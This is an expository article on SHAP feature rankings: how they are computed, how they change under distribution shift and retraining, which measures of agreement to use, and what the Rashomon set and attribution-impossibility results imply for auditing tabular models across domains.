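# When SHAP feature rankings transfer between domains, and what their instability means for auditing learned agents

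## SHAP rankings and what it means for one to transfer

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains how a predictive model uses its inputs, called features. It takes a single prediction, subtracts the model's average prediction, and divides the difference among the features. Averaging the size of each feature's share over many predictions gives it an overall score, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. The rule for dividing comes from Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought it into machine learning in 2010, and its use spread widely after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named the method SHAP.

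A SHAP ranking describes one model on one set of cases, but people usually want to apply it more widely. Suppose an auditor examines a model that forecasts the price of Bitcoin a few seconds ahead. The auditor finds that it relies mostly on order imbalance, the surplus of waiting buy orders over sell orders or the reverse, much like the model in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk, 2026). The same firm trades Litecoin with another model. Can the auditor assume that order imbalance ranks first there too, and skip examining that model?

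A hospital group opening a site in a new city faces the same question, as does a lender whose model is entering its fifth year. A domain is whatever the data come from, such as an asset, a site, a population or a period. A ranking transfers to the extent that the explanations in two domains agree. The amount of agreement the auditor finds depends on which models she compares and how she measures agreement.

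### Tables and trees

All of these models work on tabular data, in which each row is a case (a patient, a loan application, one second of trading) and each column is a feature with its own meaning, such as age or the gap between the best buying and selling prices. A single pixel of a photograph has no such meaning. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) gives credit scoring and medical diagnosis as example uses of such data.

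The usual model for these tables is a set of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests (is the patient over 60? is the blood pressure above 125?), and each end point, or leaf, holds a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree predicts 90 minutes for an operation that took 120, the second tree's target is the missing 30. The final prediction is the sum over all the trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found boosted trees more accurate than linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets. But their model of mortality risk contained 6,765 trees, far too many for a person to read, which is why a method that summarizes them with one number per feature is appealing.

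### The Shapley value by hand

Shapley proposed splitting a payoff that several players earn together by having the players join one at a time, recording how much each adds, and averaging each player's amounts over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output for one case.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a simple example in which a single tree scores disease risk from two features, fever and cough. The score is 80 for a patient with both and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 20. A patient with both symptoms therefore scores 60 points above the average, and SHAP divides those 60 points between fever and cough.

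With nothing known about the patient, the expected score is 20. If fever is considered first, the expected score rises to 40, because half of all feverish patients also cough, and fever gets 20 points. Learning of the cough then raises the score from 40 to 80, so cough gets 40. In the other order, cough gets 20 and fever gets 40. Each feature averages 30 over the two orders, and the two shares add up to the 60 points. When the researchers showed this tree to 34 people online and asked them to divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an equal split.

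If we change the tree so that a cough adds 10 points whether or not the patient has a fever, the average score becomes 25 and our patient scores 90. With fever first, fever adds 20 and cough adds 45. With cough first, cough adds 25 and fever adds 40. The averages are 30 for fever and 35 for cough, so cough correctly gets more credit.

For M features the same recipe gives the general formula

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

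where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The formula leaves open how to compute v(S), and the SHAP values depend heavily on that choice. A model usually cannot run without a value for the patient's temperature, so a missing value has to be filled in. The common choice is to keep the known features, copy the unknown ones from a collection of other cases, called the background data, and average the resulting predictions. An alternative is to copy only from cases that match the present one on the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that the two choices agree only when the features are statistically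 independent, as fever and cough are in the example.

The choice of background cases also matters. Suppose they come from a fever ward, where everyone has a fever and half the patients cough. The average score under the original tree is then 40. Learning that our patient has a fever changes nothing, because everyone in the background has one, so the cough gets all 40 remaining points. Fever's share has dropped from 30 to 0, even though the tree and the patient are the same. A SHAP value is therefore the share of one prediction credited to one feature, measured against the average prediction on the background data.

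### From one prediction to a ranking

A hundred features have about 10³⁰ subsets, so a program that worked through the SHAP formula directly would never finish. Lundberg, Erion and Lee solved this for trees with an algorithm called TreeSHAP. It goes down each tree once, tracking at every branch what proportion of all the subsets would lead there, so it doesn't have to process each subset separately. Its running time grows with the square of the trees' depth, while the direct method's time doubles with each added feature. They used it to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

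TreeSHAP has two versions, and the difference matters when comparing models. The path-dependent version needs no background file because it fills in absent features from the number of training cases that went down each branch. The interventional version uses an explicit set of background cases. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built two trees that compute exactly the same function and have almost the same statistical fit. Under the path-dependent version, the most important feature differed between the trees for a sizeable part of the data, while the Shapley values computed from background data were the same. The sign can also change. A proof in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) uses two trees with identical predictions, where the same feature gets a positive value in one tree and a negative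 value in the other.

With the path-dependent version, two rankings may differ only because the trees are laid out differently. The interventional version avoids this problem but needs a large background set, since the mean squared error of its estimates typically shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of background cases.

Features are usually ranked by global importance, which is the average absolute SHAP value of a feature over a set of cases. In the original fever tree, fever's SHAP values for the four kinds of patient (both symptoms, fever only, cough only, neither) are 30, 10, −30 and −10, so its global importance is 20. Cough's is also 20, so the two tie. In the modified tree, cough's values are 35, −35, 15 and −15, which give it a global importance of 25, so cough ranks first and fever second.

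Dropping the signs loses the direction of the effect, and averaging hides effects that are large but rare. In the mortality data, Lundberg and colleagues found medical tests with low global importance that mattered a great deal for a few people. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) raises the same concern about fairness, where the few people an average hides may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

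SHAP has mathematical guarantees. Lundberg and Lee listed three properties that a division of credit among features should have. The shares should add up to the prediction (local accuracy). An absent feature should get nothing (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's share should not fall (consistency). They showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares with all three properties, once the model and the rule for filling in absent features are fixed.

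Consistency compares two models only for the same case, and only when the feature contributes at least as much in one model as in the other for every combination of features. Our auditor can't assume this holds for two models trained on different markets. The theorem also doesn't cover what a second round of training will produce. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain in *The Attribution Impossibility* that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly, but retraining on the same data can still change which feature comes first, because many different models (called the Rashomon set) predict about equally well.

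### One model or two

There are two quite different ways to compare rankings across domains, and it is easy to run them together.

If the firm also uses its Bitcoin model on Litecoin, the auditor can explain the model's predictions on both assets and compare the rankings. This is a fixed-model comparison, and it tests whether the model relies on the same features when the cases change. Because the model is the same, any difference must come from the cases explained, the background data, or noise in the estimates.

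In the opening example, however, Litecoin has its own model, and explaining the Bitcoin model on Litecoin data would reveal nothing about the Litecoin model. The auditor needs a refit comparison, which means training and explaining a separate model in each domain, as Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk did for five cryptocurrencies. It shows whether models trained in different domains rely on the same features. That is usually the more interesting question, but the answer is harder to interpret because two models trained on the same Bitcoin data with different random seeds may also disagree. A gap between the Bitcoin and Litecoin rankings is therefore evidence about the assets only to the extent that it exceeds this retraining variation.

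### How domains differ

Statisticians describe a domain by a joint distribution of features X and outcome Y, which factors as P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X). Here P(X) describes how often each combination of features occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is given those features. Either can change without the other.

When only P(X) changes, there is an input shift, which the literature calls covariate shift or X-shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) has the example of two social platforms: a given post expresses the same sentiment on either one, but the platforms carry different mixes of posts. When P(Y|X) changes there is a relation shift, also known as concept shift or Y|X-shift. The example from the same paper is news. Two newspapers may receive the same articles, yet which of them count as local news depends on where the newspaper is. (The names vary a lot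 between authors, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) complains about it.)

A measurement shift is a change in how people or instruments record a quantity, when the quantity stays the same. For example, an aging thermometer's readings can drift even when the temperature doesn't change. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) studies sensors of this kind. In the recorded data, a measurement shift can look like either of the other two shifts, because the drifting readings have a new distribution and a new relation to whatever the model predicts.

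Relation shift is the hardest of these to extrapolate across. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that data from the first domain may contain little information about the second. Sometimes it is even unclear what a relation shift would mean. If a small coin trades at price gaps that Bitcoin never shows, there are no Bitcoin data to compare it with at those gaps. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the standard definition of a relation shift fails in such cases, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from samples.

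The fixed-model comparison also can't detect relation shift by itself, because a SHAP value depends on the model, the case and the background data, but not on the outcome. If the features keep their distribution and only their relation to the outcome changes, a fixed model's ranking stays the same while its predictions go wrong. Even perfect agreement between the rankings therefore doesn't show that the model still predicts well.

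Lundberg and colleagues avoided this problem by applying SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction, because the error also depends on the actual outcome. They trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would last, then applied it unchanged to the next three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately introduced a measurement shift by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of error attributed to the room 6 feature jumped at once. They also found a relation shift they had not introduced. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the model's error at first but later increased it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment for the condition took.

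### Measuring agreement

Suppose the auditor now has two rankings. Four measures of agreement come up again and again.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of all n features in two rankings. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked features in each list. It is the Jaccard index of the two sets, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Some papers divide by k instead. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) does this and calls the measure "feature agreement". If two top-3 lists share two features, dividing by k gives 0.67 and the Jaccard index gives 0.5, so figures from different papers should be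 compared with care.

Cosine similarity compares the importances themselves. It treats each list as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it ignores overall scale. This is useful when one asset is far more volatile than another. Global importances are never negative, so the similarity here lies between 0 and 1.

Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists and push the prediction in the same direction. Global importance has no sign, so computing sign agreement requires extra information, most simply whether high values of each feature tend to raise or lower the prediction.

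The table gives made-up importances for five features in models of two assets.

| Feature | Asset A: importance (rank) | A: high values push forecast | Asset B: importance (rank) | B: high values push forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order imbalance | 60 (1) | up | 60 (1) | down |
| Spread | 12 (2) | down | 8 (5) | down |
| Trade-price gap | 11 (3) | up | 9 (4) | up |
| Volume | 9 (4) | up | 11 (3) | up |
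| Volatility | 8 (5) | down | 12 (2) | down |

The rank differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. By that measure the rankings are unrelated, but the cosine similarity is 0.995, close to its maximum of 1. Top-1 overlap is 1, but top-3 overlap is 0.2 because the two top-three lists share one feature out of five distinct features. Sign agreement over all five features is 0.8.

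Rank correlation is low because the four minor features, whose importances are nearly equal, have changed places. Cosine similarity is high because order imbalance is far more important than the other features. An auditor can conclude that asset B's model relies mainly on order imbalance. But order imbalance is also the one feature whose sign differs, so a surplus of buyers raises the forecast for A and lowers it for B. The sign agreement of 0.8 understates this difference because it counts all five features equally.

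Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about disagreement between different methods' explanations of the same prediction. Of these, 21 counted a different set of top features as disagreement, 19 counted a different direction of effect, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. They typically looked at the top five to ten features, so top-k overlap is a suitable measure, though it ignores order within the set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore adds rank-biased overlap, which accounts for order and gives the most weight to the top of the list.

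In real data with many features, the conflict is often reversed, with a high rank correlation but a low overlap among the top features. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six kinds of model to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air or by surface, using 47 features. Rank correlations between pairs of models were 0.83 to 0.98, but the average top-5 overlap was only 0.44, or roughly three features in common out of five, and the worst pair shared just one. Most of the 47 features hardly mattered to any of the models, and agreement about those features raised the rank correlations.

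## Theory: how a change of population changes a ranking

A model often treats two populations the same way even when an auditor gets a different SHAP ranking for each. A linear model is enough to show how this can happen, because its SHAP values have a simple formula.

### A linear model

Suppose the prediction is b + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and we compute interventional SHAP values, which fill in unknown features from the background data. While xᵢ is unknown, it adds βᵢμᵢ to the expected prediction, where μᵢ is its background mean. Once we learn its value, it adds βᵢxᵢ. The difference is the same whichever other features we already know, so every order gives the same answer:

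φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use the same formula, and it holds whether or not the features are correlated. If the background data and the explained cases come from the same population, averaging the absolute values gives the global importance:

importance of xᵢ = |βᵢ| × E|xᵢ − μᵢ|

The last factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, which is its average distance from its mean. So the importance depends on both the model and the population.

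Suppose the coefficients are 3 and 2, and both features are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The mean absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the importances are 2.39 and 1.60. In a population where x₁ varies half as much, the same model gives importances of 1.20 and 1.60, so x₂ ranks first, although one more unit of x₁ still raises the prediction by 3. Similarly, if a mortality model were applied in a nursing home where everyone is between 80 and 90, age could fall down the ranking even if each extra year added as much risk as before.

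The effect of a shift in a feature's mean depends on the background data. Suppose every value of x₂ rises by 2. If the auditor draws a fresh background from the new population, the background mean rises too, and the importance of x₂ stays at 1.60. If she keeps the old background, the importance rises to about 4.03 and x₂ overtakes x₁. She can legitimately compare people with either their own population or the old one, but she can't compare a ranking computed one way with a ranking computed the other way.

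### Interactions

In a linear model, a feature's importance depends only on its own distribution. This is not true when features interact, as they usually do in boosted trees.

The simplest interaction is f = x₁x₂. If the two features are independent, the expected prediction is μ₁μ₂ when we know neither. Learning x₁ first adds (x₁ − μ₁)μ₂, while learning it after x₂ adds (x₁ − μ₁)x₂. The SHAP value is the average of the two:

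φ₁ = ½(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ + μ₂)

When a model multiplies two features, the distribution of one affects the importance of the other. For example, suppose a model predicts a hospital bill by multiplying the number of nights by the price per night. Patients stay 1 or 3 nights, the price is $200 or $800, and all four combinations are equally common. The importance of nights is then $500 and that of price is $600. If every price rises by $500, the importance of nights doubles to $1,000, because each extra night costs more. The importance of price stays at $600, because prices vary as much as before, so nights now ranks above price.

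*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a classifier that has three yes-or-no features, x, y and z, and accepts a case if at most one of them is "yes". The case being explained has "no" for all three. If x and y are each "yes" in half the population and z is "yes" in three-quarters, z gets a SHAP value of 0.25 and the others get 0.19 each. If z is "yes" in only a quarter of the population, z gets 0.08 and the others get 0.15 each. Having "no" for z is less informative when most people have it, so z drops from first to last. The scores of x and y also change, although x and y are "yes" as often as before.

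### How much change a ranking can survive

Two features keep their order if the importance of each changes by less than half the gap between them, because even if the higher one falls and the lower one rises, they can't meet. A whole ranking therefore stays the same under a change of population if every importance changes by less than half the smallest gap between adjacent features.

This margin condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the linear example the gap is 0.80, so moves below 0.40 can't change the order. The condition therefore allows the standard deviation of x₁ to fall from 1 to 0.83. But if x₂ doesn't change, the order holds until the standard deviation of x₁ reaches 0.67.

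The condition is more useful when applied to part of a ranking. For the set of top k features to stay the same, only the gap between features k and k + 1 matters. The made-up asset A in the previous section had importances of 60, 12, 11, 9 and 8. Its full order is safe only if no importance moves by more than 0.5, but order imbalance stays first as long as every importance moves by less than 24.

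Knowing the size of a change therefore helps little until we compare it with the gaps between features' importances. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* makes this point about repeated explanations of a single case, where two lists of SHAP values can be numerically close and still have different features at the top. The same comparison matters for retraining, since Caraker and colleagues show that how often two features swap places depends on how much their importances vary relative to the gap between them.

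Cifuentes and colleagues used California housing data to test how often rankings stay the same when the population changes. They trained a decision tree to predict whether house prices in a district were above average, using eight features, each reduced to two values. Then they drew small samples to estimate how common each value was, and treated the spread of the estimates as a range of possible populations. A SHAP value is linear in each of these frequencies separately, so the largest and smallest differences between two features' SHAP values occur at the corners of the range. With eight features, there are 256 corners.

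For one district, samples of 0.4% of the data were enough to establish that closeness to the ocean and median income were the top two features. Their order was less certain, since income came first at 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, the ocean feature always came first, but the top three features still depended on the choice of population for 4 of the 20 districts examined. Even with samples of 12.8%, the full ranking depended on that choice for 10 of the 20. A global ranking may well be steadier than these single-district rankings because it averages over many cases.

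The researchers also found a case where the margin condition would have been too strict. The possible scores for the age of the housing overlapped with those of three other features, yet age outranked all three at every corner because the extreme scores didn't occur together. Checking the corners directly is more precise than comparing ranges, but the number of corners doubles with each feature. The researchers proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in general whether one feature always outranks another, even for a single decision tree.

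### True to the model or true to the data

The alternative to interventional SHAP is conditional SHAP (Chen and colleagues call it "observational"), which fills in unknown features only from matching cases. The two versions respond very differently when correlations change.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. Two features each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and the model outputs x₁. In the first population the features are always equal. Interventional SHAP gives x₂ a value of zero, because the model doesn't use it. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ half the credit, because learning x₂ reveals x₁. The two features therefore tie under conditional SHAP, each with an importance of 0.25.

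Now suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent in a second population. Under conditional SHAP, the importance of x₁ rises to 0.5 and that of x₂ falls to zero. An auditor would see a tie turn into a clear order, although the model and the distribution of each feature on its own are unchanged. The interventional importances are 0.5 and 0 in both populations.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on whether we want to be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they tried both on real datasets. They first trained a model of loan default, then tried to lower each applicant's predicted risk by setting features to their average values in order of SHAP value. The risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features that the model hardly used. They also took gene measurements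 from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a sparse linear model trained on this data, the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes. The model had picked one gene from each correlated group, not always the right one, and conditional SHAP spread the credit over the group.

Interventional SHAP is usually the better choice for a fixed-model comparison, because the auditor wants to know what the model relies on. Conditional SHAP could still help auditors detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave that feature credit because it correlates with other features, such as waist size.

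The interventional version also has drawbacks. It evaluates the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a very large waist with a very low body mass index, where the output may mean little. Changes in correlation leave it unaffected only if the model has no interactions. In the product model above, a correlation between x₁ and x₂ lowers each SHAP value by half their covariance. The name can also mislead because, as Janzing and colleagues stress, the intervention is on the model's input, not on the patient. Changing a blood test result that has a large interventional SHAP value would change the prediction, but changing the patient's blood might do nothing for the disease.

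### When a refitted model should agree

In a refit comparison, the coefficients can change as well as the deviations. The usual reason to expect the coefficients to stay the same is that the relationships are causal.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, explain that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when the environment changes in ways that don't act on the outcome itself, because the same mechanism still produces it. This may fail if a direct cause is missing from the data, or if we use an indirect cause in place of a direct one. In one of their examples, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in data from gene-knockout experiments than in ordinary data. But among samples with the same activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of data.

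Ordinary training, however, uses whatever predicts the outcome, whether or not it is a cause, including proxies such as the outcome's own effects. Suppose smoke exposure damages the lungs, the damage shows up in a blood test, and we want to predict the damage from the exposure and the test. Let exposure have variance 1, let damage be exposure plus noise of variance 1, and let the test result be damage plus laboratory error, all normally distributed. In a hospital with a precise laboratory (error variance 0.25), the best prediction is 0.2 × exposure + 0.8 × test. In a second hospital with a less precise one (error variance 4), it is 0.8 × exposure + 0.2 × test. The importances of exposure and test are 0.16 and 0.96 in the first hospital, and 0.64 and 0.39 in the second.

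So the ranking reverses even though the disease works identically in both places. A model that used only exposure would have a coefficient of 1 in both hospitals, but it would predict less accurately in both, so a developer would have little reason to choose it. Even a purely causal model can't guarantee a stable ranking, because the spread of each cause can still change when invariance keeps the coefficients the same.

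Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports an example that fits the theory, in which a model without causal constraints had lower error on data like its training data but higher error once the correlations between features changed. But *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks on real tabular data in which ordinary boosted trees and neural networks consistently matched or beat methods designed to find invariant relations. One possible reason is that the features in these datasets are mostly causes of the outcome, which would leave few proxies to avoid. These comparisons measure accuracy, though, and a model can stay accurate while its ranking changes.

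The choice of units can also affect transfer. A one-dollar gap between buying and selling prices is a far larger share of Litecoin's price than of Bitcoin's, so a model trained on dollar gaps for Bitcoin will make errors on Litecoin. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the price fixes this, provided the outcome really depends on percentages. Refitting a linear model in the new domain also mostly removes the problem. If a feature's values are 1,000 times smaller in one domain only because of its units, the fitted coefficient is 1,000 times larger and the importance is unchanged. For refitted linear models, relative units therefore help mainly when the price moves a lot within a domain.

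Relative units aren't always enough to make a model transfer. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, predicted the effect of a gene-silencing tool from gene activity, which they expressed both in absolute terms and as a rank within each sample. A linear model trained on one human cell line and tested on another reached a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effect, nearly matching the 0.44 it reached when trained and tested on the second line. But when they trained it on day 2 data and tested it on day 7 data, the correlation was 0.01, and boosted trees reached 0.06. Models that used only the absolute features also failed to transfer across time. Feature importances were fairly stable across cell lines but changed sharply over time.

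This collapse may have occurred partly because the researchers defined the effect as the day-7 response minus the day-2 response. High activity on day 2 would therefore tend to go with a low score, and high activity on day 7 with a high one.

### Using SHAP values to detect and explain a shift

Since SHAP values depend on the population, they can also help detect that it has changed. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) computed a model's SHAP values for held-out cases from the old population and for cases from a new one, then trained a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its features the same way as before.

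Comparing the distributions of SHAP values, rather than the raw data, filters out changes that don't matter to the model, such as a shift in a feature unrelated to the outcome. It can also detect changes that don't appear in any single feature's distribution. In one test, the researchers trained boosted trees to predict the product of two features, then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. The distributions of the features' SHAP values clearly changed, even though each feature's own distribution stayed the same.

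They also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and applied it to every state in 2018. The SHAP values from California in 2018 were the hardest to tell apart from those from 2014, and the values from Puerto Rico were the easiest, mostly because of the citizenship feature. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a relation shift, a limit it shares with any comparison of SHAP values that keeps the model fixed.

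An explanation shift need not change the ranking either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) discusses the model f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. If the features exchange ranges, the distribution of the predictions stays the same, but the distribution of the SHAP values changes. When SHAP values are computed against the old background data, both importances rise from 0.25 to 1, so the features are tied before and after the exchange.

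*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these methods, aims to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two populations rather than just detect a shift. It still uses Shapley's rule, but the players are now changes in the population, such as a rise in the share of applicants who have jobs.

Suppose a decision tree approves 20% of applicants without jobs, 40% of those with low-paid jobs and 80% of those with well-paid jobs. At first, half of the applicants have jobs, and half of those jobs are well paid, so the tree approves 40% overall. Later both shares rise to three-quarters, and approvals rise to 57.5%. Changing the employment share first adds 10 points, and changing it second adds 12.5. Averaged over the two orders, employment accounts for 11.25 points of the increase and better pay for the other 6.25.

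A single tree explains its own shift completely. For a set of trees, the method tries each one and keeps the tree that leaves the least of the overall shift unexplained. For other models, it trains a small tree as a stand-in. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between randomly chosen pairs of US states and years, covering five census prediction tasks from 2014 to 2018. For every type of model, it left less than 6% of the shift unexplained on average. But they trained each model on both populations, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when a model is applied to a population it wasn't trained on. The choice of tree also matters a lot, since the median tree in a random forest did substantially worse than the best one.

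Their explanations can be very specific. In one example, they built two populations from different mixtures of states, and a tree predicted that 29% of people in the first had public health coverage, against 35% in the second. About 4.2 of those six percentage points came from a fall in the share of disabled people who lived in Alaska. An auditor would still need to find out why the tree predicts less coverage for disabled Alaskans, and whether that prediction is right.

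ShapShift explains changes in the average prediction. The average prediction and the feature ranking can each change without the other. For example, halving the spread of x₁ in the linear model with coefficients 3 and 2 reverses the ranking but leaves the average prediction the same, so ShapShift has no shift to explain.

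## Theory: why equally good models rank correlated features differently

Rankings can change even when the population stays the same. If two features carry nearly the same information, many models predict about equally well but rely on the two features to different degrees, and which of these models training produces depends on chance.

### The Rashomon set

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), four witnesses describe the same encounter in different ways. Statisticians borrowed the name for the situation in which many models fit the same data about equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it precisely. Choose a class of models, a reference model that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class whose expected loss (squared error, for example) is at most ε above that of the reference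 model:

R(ε) = { f : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

They then ask how much the models in this set need a given feature. Their measure, model reliance, is the model's expected loss after we scramble the feature, divided by its ordinary loss. Scrambling gives each case the value from some other case, so the feature keeps its distribution but carries no information about the outcome. A reliance of 2 means the loss doubles, and a reliance of 1 means the model does just as well without the information.

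The lowest and highest reliance on a feature among models in the Rashomon set form a range. If the highest reliance is low, no good model depends much on the feature, and a developer can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest is high, every good model depends on it. Reliance measures a feature's effect on accuracy while SHAP measures its effect on outputs, but near-duplicate features cause the same problem for both.

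The range can even help analyze a model that outsiders can't inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They fitted their own models to predict the scores and concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

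### Two nearly identical features

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation ρ of 0.99, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 1. The best model gives both features a coefficient of 1. If we change the coefficients to 1 + d and 1 − d, the mean squared error rises by 2d²(1 − ρ), or 0.02d², so even a large change in the coefficients barely raises the error.

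| Model | Mean squared error | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1.005 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 1.005 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2x₁ | 1.020 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 2x₂ | 1.020 | 0 | 1.60 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, all five models are in the Rashomon set. Their reliance on x₁ and on x₂ each ranges from about 1 to about 8.8, but their reliance on the pair, measured by scrambling both features together, stays between about 8.3 and 9.4. Every good model relies on the pair, but the data hardly determine how that reliance is split between the two features. At a correlation of 0.5, by contrast, the model 2x₁ would have twice the error of the best model.

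Looking at the two ranges separately hides that a good model can't rely heavily on both x₁ and x₂ individually. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) avoids this by mapping each good model to its reliance on all the features at once.

Ordinary training produces such disagreements too. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on 1,000 simulated cases with four features. The first two features had a correlation of 0.75 and played identical roles in the formula for the outcome, the third mattered less, and the fourth was irrelevant. All five networks predicted well, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 for an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91.

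The researchers then explained the prediction for a case in which every feature had the same value. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁. The fifth ranked x₁ first, and it had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no good reason to dismiss it. All five ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, and x₃ above x₄. Laberge and colleagues propose keeping only the orderings that all good models share. This gives a partial order, in which x₁ and x₂ are both above x₃ but neither is above the other.

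### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem they call the Attribution Impossibility. They define three properties that an auditor might want in a ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce. It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

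The theorem's only premise is the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in the same correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. If this holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Suppose that some ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Let f be a model that gives more importance to feature j than to feature k, and f′ a model that does the reverse. Since the ranking is complete, it must put one of the two features above the other. If it puts j above k, stability requires the same order for f′, which contradicts faithfulness to f′. If it puts k above j, stability requires the same order for f, which contradicts faithfulness to f.

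With faithfulness defined this strictly, the proof doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires the reverse, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both. Completeness matters if faithfulness requires only that the ranking never contradict a model. A stable ranking can then leave j and k tied, unless completeness is required. This is why the theorem doesn't rule out Laberge and colleagues' partial order. Averaging importances over many models aims for a similar result.

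The result follows almost immediately from the premise, since one fixed list can't match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues more or less concede this in an appendix, where they call Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting "much deeper".

Their argument for when the premise holds is more useful. Suppose two features are symmetric, meaning that exchanging them leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged, as in the example above.

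Swapping the two inputs of any model that gives x₁ more credit produces a new model with the same expected loss but with the two features' importances exchanged. For example, 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ becomes 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. This swap is possible with boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and linear models.

### Why a fixed order matches at most half the models

If two features are symmetric and the training method has no built-in preference between them, each is equally likely to rank higher. Any fixed order of the two therefore agrees with half of the models, or fewer if some models give an exact tie. Five symmetric features have 120 equally likely orders, so a fixed order of all five matches 1 model in 120.

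The rank correlation between the fixed list and a model's list averages zero. Caraker and colleagues give the average as −1/(m − 1) for m features, but this must be a mistake. For two features their formula gives −1, which would mean that every model ranks the features in the opposite order to the fixed list, when half of the models rank them in the same order.

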